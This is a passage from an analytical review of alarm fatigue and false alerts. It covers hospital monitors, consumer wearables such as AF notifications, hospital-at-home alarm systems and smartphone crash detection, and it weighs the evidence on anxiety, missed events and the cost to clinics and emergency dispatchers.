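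In 2010, the American press reported the death of a patient at a well-known medical centre. The monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Drew and colleagues quote federal investigators, who concluded that this was a sign of alarm fatigue and that the fatigue had contributed to the death.

In a 2013 alert, the Joint Commission counted 98 alarm-related events in American hospitals between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal. Bonafide and colleagues note that the Commission named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* (Sowan, Staggers and colleagues, 2021) states that bedside monitors account for more alarm-related deaths than any other device.

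These reports are good evidence that patients have died after alarms that nobody answered, but weaker evidence about why. Hospitals reported the events voluntarily, so the total is probably too low, and it doesn't show how often staff miss an alarm without serious harm. Investigators also already knew the outcome when they identified the cause. Staff who don't remember an alarm may have stopped noticing the sound, but they may also have been busy with another patient or too far away to hear it.

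None of the response-time studies described here links a nurse's alarm exposure to a patient's death. Such a study would have to be very large because actionable alarms are rare. In 210 hours of video, Bonafide and colleagues recorded five alarms for critical heart rhythms, and all five were invalid.

### Whether fewer alarms make patients safer

Paine and colleagues found eight studies of practical ways to reduce excessive alarms. Most reported fewer alarms, but only five examined safety, and several made many changes at once.

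The results on safety are mixed. In a randomised trial in a recovery room, lowering the blood oxygen limit from 90% to 85% cut alarms by 61%. But 6% of patients had low oxygen for more than a minute, compared with 2% under the standard limit. On a children's ward, a package of changes reduced alarms from 180 to 40 per patient per day, and staff reported no missed emergencies.

An adult hospital ward began monitoring every patient's oxygen levels, with wide alarm limits and delays to limit alarms. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and there were only about four alarms per patient per day. Because the ward introduced the monitoring and these alarm settings together, the drop in rescues can't be credited to fewer alarms. The result does show that a ward can monitor everyone without overwhelming its staff.

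Training seems to help a little. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports a before-and-after test of an alarm manual, in which the share of alarms that nurses handled effectively rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. For more than half of the alarms, nurses still responded late, silenced the alarm or did not respond.

Recent research has focused more on nurses' wellbeing. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) cites findings that 75–79% of intensive care nurses have alarm-related stress and sleep problems. *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality* (2026) took all its measurements at one point in time, so it can't establish whether alarm fatigue causes burnout or burnt-out nurses find alarms harder to bear.

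### A single wearer at home

Most wearers get far too few alerts to cause sensory overload. An intensive care bed produced 187 audible alarms a day, whereas the seizure wristband averaged less than one. Apple's AF feature notified about one participant in 200 over four months. Overload is more plausible for a few people, such as the 49 Swiss patients whose defibrillator vests sounded at least once a day.

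Discounting is much more likely to carry over, because it depends on the share of alerts that are true, not on how many there are. The hypoglycaemia network had a PPV of 14%. If its errors were independent, the first five alerts would all be false for 47% of wearers (0.86⁵), and at almost five alerts a day they would arrive within about a day. If errors clustered, long runs of false alerts would be more common for some wearers. For someone who never develops AF, every AF alert is false, whatever the product's average PPV.

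Wearers also have less information than the people in the experiments. Manzey and colleagues gave students 100 practice decisions, sounded a buzzer after each mistake, and then told them exactly how reliable the alarms were. A wearer may never learn whether an AF alert was false, because a normal ECG the next day could mean the episode had ended.

In other ways, a wearer is better placed than a ward nurse. The wearer has only one patient to think about, and nurses with one patient responded fastest. The wearer also has a personal stake in the result. The laboratory results suggest that people may tolerate a large share of false alerts if checking is quick, as with a blood pressure cuff or a look at a sleeping child, but that this tolerance may fail when they are busy. Those results come from students in a simulated chemical plant, so the prediction needs testing on people who have worn a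 device for months.

False alerts might also make wearers trust the absence of an alert less, as in the joystick experiment. They might then keep checking a normal pulse, which could make them more anxious. The opposite mistake is to trust the absence of an alert too much, for example by taking no hypertension alert as proof of normal blood pressure.

The largest difference is that a wearer can switch the feature off without anyone's permission. On the children's wards, nurses needed a doctor's order to change a monitor's limits, and if they ignored one alarm, the next would still sound. Nobody else is listening for a wearer's alerts. Switching the feature off reduces its sensitivity to zero and stops the alerts that might have changed the wearer's mind.

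The harm from a slow response depends on the condition. Someone who takes a few days to act on an AF notification usually comes to little harm. A parent who took 10.4 minutes to answer a seizure alarm, the median response time on the children's ward, would arrive long after most convulsions had ended.

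## What false alerts cost wearers, clinics and emergency services

A false alert is a burden even when people respond to it promptly. The wearer may spend a minute dismissing it, or it may lead to a heart scan or send a deputy to ask the ski patrol about a skier who is already back on the lift. The burden of each false alert matters as much as the number of alerts, because it determines how many false ones are tolerable.

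### Anxiety from alerts and anxiety from tracking

A smartwatch can worry its wearer by sending false alerts or by letting them check their heartbeat at any hour. Most studies can't separate these two effects. The Pulsewatch trial, which tested a watch that detects atrial fibrillation on stroke survivors, comes closest, because researchers analysed false alerts in its first phase and the effect of having the watch in its second.

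The first phase produced the 35 false AF alerts described earlier. Tran and colleagues used questionnaires from before and after the 14 days to compare the ten people who received these alerts with 70 who received none. They found no measurable difference in anxiety. However, self-rated physical health, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell 7.5 points further in the alerted group, and confidence in managing symptoms fell 8.3 points further. Relative to people without alerts, physical health scores fell 14 points in the five people who had more than two false alerts and one point in the five who had one or two.

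Tran and colleagues suggest that the harm begins above some threshold number of alerts, which is plausible, but their evidence comes from five people. A 14-point drop is about one and a half times the standard deviation of this score among the trial's participants, which is a large effect for two weeks of notifications. The analysis did not adjust for other differences between the groups. Also, 11 of the 35 alerts came from other irregular rhythms, which some people can feel, so those wearers may have felt worse because of the rhythms themselves.

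*Anxiety, patient activation, and quality of life among stroke survivors prescribed smartwatches* (Paul, Tran and colleagues, 2023) describes a second phase in which researchers randomly gave 54 people the watch for 30 days and left 56 without heart monitoring. Anxiety scores rose significantly with the watch in an unadjusted comparison. After adjustment for differences between the groups, such as diabetes and the use of blood thinners, the rise was 1.4 points on a 21-point scale and no longer significant (P = 0.08).

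Paul and colleagues' data are less reassuring than their conclusion that prescribing the watch does not adversely affect patients. The standard error implies a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 3.0 points for the difference in anxiety scores, and the cut-offs for mild and moderate anxiety are only five points apart. Excluding the six people whose watches had prompted them to hold still for a closer reading did not change the result, so if the watch did raise anxiety, constant monitoring is a likelier cause than the alerts.

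Two case reports describe severe reactions to tracking. *When smartwatches contribute to health anxiety in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Rosman, Gehi and Lampert, 2020) describes a patient who made 916 ECG recordings. *The electrocardiogram on the wrist* (Zenzes, Seba and Portocarrero Vivero-Fäh, 2023) describes a 27-year-old man with no known illness who had chest pain, read too much into his unremarkable watch ECGs, panicked and sought emergency care. A more accurate AF detector would not have helped him, because he was reacting to the recordings themselves.

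Rosman later led a larger study, *Wearable Devices, Health Care Use, and Psychological Well-Being* (2024), which compared 83 AF patients who used wearables with similar patients who did not. One in five users felt anxious after irregular rhythm notifications and always contacted their doctors about them. Users were also more preoccupied with their symptoms than non-users. But 64% felt safer with the device, according to AJMC, a journal on managed care, and 45% checked it every day. Everyone in the study had already been diagnosed with AF, so many of the notifications were probably correct, and the results are better evidence about living with a monitor than about false alerts.

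In *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals*, Pastapur, Pescatore and colleagues (2023) interviewed 76 participants in a Michigan health study who had reported an irregular heartbeat notification. Only five turned out to have AF. Twenty-six felt mildly anxious about the notification and six moderately anxious, although the group's average anxiety score was in the normal range. Most of the notifications came from a home blood pressure cuff, so the worry isn't limited to watches.

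Interviews with patients help explain why the surveys point both ways. In *Experiences of Patients With Atrial Fibrillation Using Technology to Personalize Self-Care Decision-Making*, people without symptoms found tracking invaluable because it alerted them to episodes they would otherwise have missed. In *Patient experiences with a smartwatch 1L-ECG versus traditional Holter monitoring*, patients felt safe when the watch's automatic reading was normal and anxious when it was abnormal. The researchers suggest hiding the automatic result from patients. That would spare them some false alarms, but it would also remove the reassurance and require a clinician to read every recording.

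There is much less evidence on how many people switch alerts off or stop wearing a device because of them. Low wear time alone doesn't show that alerts are the cause. Zahradka, Geoghan and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Remote Vital Sign Monitoring and Alarms*, analysed data from 76 patients who received hospital-level care at home and wore a sensor on the upper arm. The median patient wore it for 65% of the stay, and patients took it off about twice a day. The alarms in that system are for the care team, so false alarms are unlikely to be the main reason patients removed the sensor. To show that false alerts lead people to abandon a device, a study would have to compare people who get many of them with people who get few.

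### What follows an alert at the clinic

*From wrist to heart* (El-Medany, Birdi and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the people whom the Apple Watch notified in the Apple Heart Study contacted a healthcare provider, and more than a third were advised to have further tests. The watch notified 0.52% of participants over four months. At these rates, of a million wearers, about 5,200 would be notified, 2,600 would contact a provider and 1,700 would be advised to have tests.

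Some of this follow-up is useful even when it finds no AF. Among notified participants whose ECG patches showed no AF, 40% had another arrhythmia, mostly premature beats. Of 249 who later answered questions about their health, 76 (31%) reported that they had since been diagnosed with AF. These are self-reports, but they suggest a fair number of the notifications that looked false were early or had caught an episode the patch missed.

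Wyatt and colleagues reviewed the records of patients who sought care at the Mayo Clinic in connection with the Apple Watch's pulse alerts. Muoio reports in *Apple Watch's abnormal pulse feature driving many unnecessary healthcare visits* that only 11.4% received a new heart diagnosis that called for action. Among patients who came in after an alert, about one in seven received such a diagnosis. Wyatt and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of a high false positive rate.

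One diagnosis in seven visits is a PPV of about 14%, which is low, but the other six visits were not necessarily wasted. The yield per visit doesn't reflect what each visit cost. A visit in which a doctor records an ECG, finds a normal rhythm and sends the patient home costs much less than one in which the doctor orders a series of scans.

Several studies suggest that wearables lead to more treatment as well as more visits. *Association of Wearable Device Use With Pulse Rate and Health Care Use* (Wang, Nielsen and colleagues, 2021) compared 125 AF patients who used wearables with 500 similar patients who did not. Over the next 90 days, 17.6% of the users had an ablation, a procedure that scars small areas of the heart to block faulty signals, compared with 7.4% of the others. Average pulse rate, used as a measure of how well treatment was working, was about the same in both groups. In Rosman's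 study, AF-related health care use over nine months averaged 4.05 for wearable users and 2.70 for non-users.

Neither comparison can show that the watch caused the extra care. Wang and colleagues identified users by searching doctors' notes for mentions of a device. A patient whose doctor writes about the watch has probably brought it to the appointment because something seemed wrong, and such a patient is more likely to have an ablation anyway. Matching on age, medication and earlier visits can remove only part of this difference. The UNC School of Medicine, where Rosman works, also says it is unclear whether the patients who contacted their doctors needed to.

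Randomised trials avoid this problem, and their results so far have been more favourable to the devices. In the EQUAL trial, Dutch researchers randomly assigned 437 people aged 65 and over with an elevated risk of stroke to usual care or to six months with an Apple Watch. TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients* reports that the watch raised the share of people diagnosed with AF by 7.3 percentage points, or one extra case for every 14 people screened. In the watch group, 5.9% visited an emergency department, compared with 8.3% in the usual-care group. The difference was not statistically significant, but there was no sign of a large increase in visits from worried patients.

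In EQUAL, 17 of the 37 people with at least one watch ECG first labelled AF did not have it, a PPV of 54%. These false alerts probably caused little trouble because two trained nurses read every recording within 24 hours and consulted a cardiologist about suspicious ones before anyone phoned the patient. That review took staff time. Patients sent a median of 21 recordings each, so the nurses read very roughly 290 recordings for each extra case found.

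The size of the benefit is uncertain too. The abstract of *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* gives a 95% interval of 1.66 to 11.66 for the relative increase in detection. Every diagnosed patient started taking a blood thinner, but the trial was too small to establish whether this prevented strokes, and earlier screening trials had mixed results on stroke prevention. Apple lent the watches and paid travel expenses for two of the researchers.

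A second randomised trial gave smartwatch ECGs to people who had just had an ablation. After a year, doctors had detected a return of AF in 52.9% of the watch group and 34.9% of the others, and the watch group had fewer unplanned hospital admissions, according to Consultant360, a medical education site. A reading sent from home may replace a trip to hospital.

Pastapur and colleagues tested an even cheaper form of follow-up. They asked 74 of the people with irregular heartbeat notifications to record six ECGs at home with an Apple Watch, ideally over three days, and a clinician reviewed them. Of the 59 who sent at least one, 54 had a normal or slow rhythm and needed no further follow-up. The other five received a seven-day monitor by post. Over the next three years, medical records showed only one further AF diagnosis in the whole group. The main weakness is that 15 people, a fifth of the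 group, never sent a recording, so their notifications remained unresolved.

### Alarms from patients treated at home

In hospital-at-home programmes, patients who would otherwise occupy a ward bed stay at home while staff monitor them remotely. A false alarm is harder to check there than on a ward, since nobody can look through the door. *The Clinical Utility of Traditional and Machine Learning Alarms* (2026) compares three kinds of alarm on data from 526 such patients, with a median age of 71:

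- Threshold alarms responded to a fall, or to a heart rate or breathing rate outside limits that the clinical team had set.
- Machine-learning alarms came from an algorithm that looked for unusual patterns in heart rate, breathing rate and activity.
- Score alarms used the National Early Warning Score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs.

The researchers counted an alarm as useful if it was associated with a change in the patient's care. The published rates are per patient-hour, so a nurse's workload depends on how many patients the nurse covers. The table assumes one nurse covering ten patients for a 12-hour shift, or 120 patient-hours.

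| | Threshold | Machine learning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms per patient-hour | 0.132 | 0.032 | 0.005 |
| PPV | 7.3% | 18.1% | 24.7% |
| Alarms per shift | 15.8 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Useful alarms per shift | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| Alarms without use per shift | 14.7 | 3.1 | 0.45 |

A nurse using threshold alarms would get about one every 45 minutes, or 16 in 12 hours, and about 15 of those would be false. With machine learning, the nurse would get about one every three hours. A nurse responsible for 20 patients would get twice as many alarms with either method.

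The researchers concluded that the newer alarms are promising for reducing alarm fatigue, and the table supports that. But the systems that raised fewer alarms also raised fewer useful ones. Machine learning raised about 60% as many useful alarms as the thresholds did, and the score raised about 13% as many, or one every seven shifts. Some of the lost alarms may have been repeats about the same problem, which would make the loss less important.

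Switching from machine learning to thresholds would add about 12 alarms a shift, but only about one useful alarm every two shifts. That is 25 useless alarms for each extra useful one, compared with about five when switching from the score to machine learning. If each alarm means a 15-minute phone call, a nurse would spend more than six hours on calls for each extra useful alarm from the thresholds. A programme might still accept that for very fragile patients.

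None of the three methods was good at identifying the patients who came to harm. For a combined measure of safety events, the AUROC was 0.557 for thresholds, 0.578 for the score and 0.656 for machine learning, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Biofourmis, a company that sells remote monitoring technology, funded the study.

The settings can matter even more than the type of alarm. Zahradka and colleagues, who worked for the company that makes the arm sensor, replayed their 76 patients' data through three sets of rules while varying how often the software checked the readings and how long it averaged them. They divided the stays into 3,270 four-hour periods. Depending on the rules and settings, at least one alarm would have gone off in as few as 65 of those periods (2%) or as many as 3,113 (95%).

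Rules that set a limit for each vital sign separately caused the most alarms. Even with one reading every 12 hours, 93% of patients triggered at least one alarm. Rules that mostly required two or more abnormal signs within 30 seconds of each other caused the fewest. With those rules, checking every 15 minutes instead of every 12 hours meant 48 times as many readings but only 0.9 more alarm periods per patient per day. The researchers did not check which alarms were true, so the data don't show which setting is best.

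### Automatic emergency calls

Since 2022, new iPhones and some Apple Watches have called emergency services when their sensors detect what looks like a severe car crash and the owner doesn't respond within 20 seconds. Apple developed the detector using laboratory crashes, real crashes and ordinary driving. In its first winter, skiers' falls also triggered it.

The Colorado Sun (2022) collected counts from dispatch centres near ski resorts in December 2022. Android Authority gives a January count from a *New York Times* report. The figure for Cook County, Minnesota, comes from its sheriff, quoted in Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*.

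| Dispatch centre | Period | Automated calls |
|---|---|---|
| Summit County, Colorado | one weekend, December 2022 | 71, none of them an emergency |
| Summit County, Colorado | 13–22 January 2023 | 185 |
| Pitkin County, Colorado | December 2022 | 15–20 a day |
| Vail, Colorado | December 2022 | about 20 a day |
| Grand County, Colorado | December 2022 | 20–30 a day |
| Cook County, Minnesota | from 1 December | 155 false calls |

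Cook County's sheriff estimated that the 155 calls took nearly 30 hours of staff time, or about 12 minutes each. Dispatchers first try to call the phone back. In Summit County, if nobody answers, a deputy asks the ski patrol to check the location. The Livermore Fire District reports that responders have often had to track down the source of a call and found an unharmed person who didn't know the device had made it.

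Like the check-in on Google's loss-of-pulse detector, the 20-second countdown is meant to let the wearer stop a false alert. It works badly during skiing, which causes false detections, because the phone is deep inside a padded jacket and the skier doesn't notice the countdown.

Apple sent a team to Colorado and made changes, according to Summit County's communications director. The phone now waits ten seconds after detecting a crash, then counts down for another ten with loud whoops. It is unclear how much the updates helped. In December, the county's sheriff had complained that an earlier update made no difference and that his centre still received up to 20 calls a day. The January count averages 18.5 a day. MacRumors (2023) reported in early February that dispatchers were still complaining about skiers' calls. The communications director wanted the phone to cancel the call if it detected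 the owner moving again. This would cancel many false calls but also some real ones, since people with serious injuries can sometimes walk.

Dispatch centres also responded differently. "We are not in the practice of disregarding calls," said the interim director in Summit County. In Grand County, dispatchers often screened the automated calls and did not ring back unless something else suggested trouble. Psychologists saw the same discounting in the laboratory, and it is a reasonable policy when so few calls from the slopes are true. But an injured skier there may not get help after their phone makes an automated call.

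Some officials have asked people to switch the feature off. A director at the National Emergency Number Association, which represents American emergency call centres, advised skiers to turn it off or leave the device behind. First responders say people should turn it back on before driving, which is easy to forget. Among the automated calls Vail's dispatchers received that December, they reported one real emergency, a car crash in which two iPhones called at the same moment.

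Control centres in Bavaria say more than 90% of automatic alarms are false, according to Euro Security's *Automatic emergency calls keep control centres on their toes* (2025). The Björn Steiger Foundation, a German charity for emergency care, has warned that false calls from smartwatch fall detection tie up rescuers, as heise online's *Google Pixel Watch 3 detects cardiac arrest and alerts rescuers* reports. But the foundation welcomed the Pixel Watch 3's loss-of-pulse feature, because it could bring help to people who collapse with nobody nearby.

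In *Integrating smartwatch-based out-of-hospital cardiac arrest detection into resuscitation systems*, volunteers who respond to nearby cardiac arrests expected that watch alerts would leave them less sure of what they would find. They suggested letting volunteers choose whether to receive these alerts.

Automatic calls from cars can be much more reliable. Cars in Britain and the EU have a system called eCall, which usually triggers when an airbag opens. In the UK in 2024, only about a third of its automatic calls were false, compared with about three-quarters of the calls people made by pressing the button, according to the RAC Foundation's *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms* (2025). An airbag rarely opens without a serious impact, whereas a phone has to infer a crash from movement, sound and air pressure, and its owner also carries it outside the car.

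### Missed cases and false reassurance

Detectors tuned to avoid false alerts can miss many events. In the validation study that heise online describes, Google's loss-of-pulse detector made one false call in 7.75 user-years but missed 31% of simulated cardiac arrests. Apple's hypertension feature does not notify 59% of people with the condition.

Missed events harm wearers who rely on the device instead of another safeguard, for example by skipping a blood pressure check or delaying a call for an ambulance. But someone whose heart stops while alone is no worse off with a watch that fails to notice than with no watch.

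Chest pain is the most dangerous case. Wearable ECGs can sometimes confirm a heart attack, because a large abnormality in the trace is rarely a false positive. But a normal trace from a single-lead watch cannot safely rule one out, according to *Wearable Electrocardiogram Technologies for the Early Detection of Acute Coronary Syndromes*. *Ethical Challenges With Smartwatch-Based Screening for Atrial Fibrillation* adds that acutely ill or elderly people may misunderstand the Apple Watch's warning that it detects only AF. The interviews described above suggest the risk is real, since patients felt safer after a normal reading. However, both papers describe possible harm, and neither counts people who were harmed this way.

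### How the cost of checking sets the limit

Under the cost-benefit condition given earlier, the tolerable number of false alerts per true alert is B / C, the benefit of a true alert divided by the cost of a false one. Halving the cost of checking therefore doubles this number. A false hypertension alert, which requires a week of cuff readings, is easier to tolerate than a false alert that leads to a heart scan.

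Follow-up often has two steps, a cheap check for everyone and an expensive one for the people whom the first check doesn't clear. The average cost of a false alert is then:

C = cost of the first check + (share not cleared × cost of the second check)

In the Michigan study, five of the 59 people who sent ECGs (8%) needed a seven-day monitor. Suppose that reviewing someone's ECGs takes ten minutes of staff time, and that supplying and reading a monitor takes two hours. With these invented times, the average is about 20 minutes per notification, compared with 120 if everyone received a monitor. A clinic that checks ECGs first could therefore tolerate six times as many false alerts for the same benefit. This slightly overstates the advantage, because it ignores the people who never sent a recording and any AF that the short ECGs missed.

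Emergency calls seem to pass the same test easily. If a centre had 20 false calls a day and one real crash a month, it would handle about 600 false calls for each real one. At 12 minutes each, the false calls would take 120 hours, or $6,000 of staff time at $50 an hour. That is very little to pay for a call that saves a life, as some do. Pitkin County's dispatch director said automatic alerts from watches had helped fallen hikers and residents, and Euro Security cites cases of unconscious people whom nobody else had seen.

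The financial cost of false calls doesn't include the delay to other callers. Centres generally answer calls in the order they arrive, and Cook County has one dispatcher on duty at a time. If 20 false calls came during the eight hours when the lifts run, and each occupied the dispatcher for 12 minutes, they would take up half the dispatcher's time. Three would take up about 7%. Other people probably do some of the work in those 12 minutes, so the real share is lower, but the twentieth false call of the day still does more harm than the third. The tolerable number of false calls therefore depends on how many dispatchers are free as well as on how many lives the feature saves.

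A false hypertension alert mostly burdens the person who chose to turn the feature on. When a skier's device makes a false crash call, the burden falls on the county and other callers, while Apple sets the threshold and the skier gets the protection. Neither Apple nor the skier has much reason to notice the problem until dispatchers complain.
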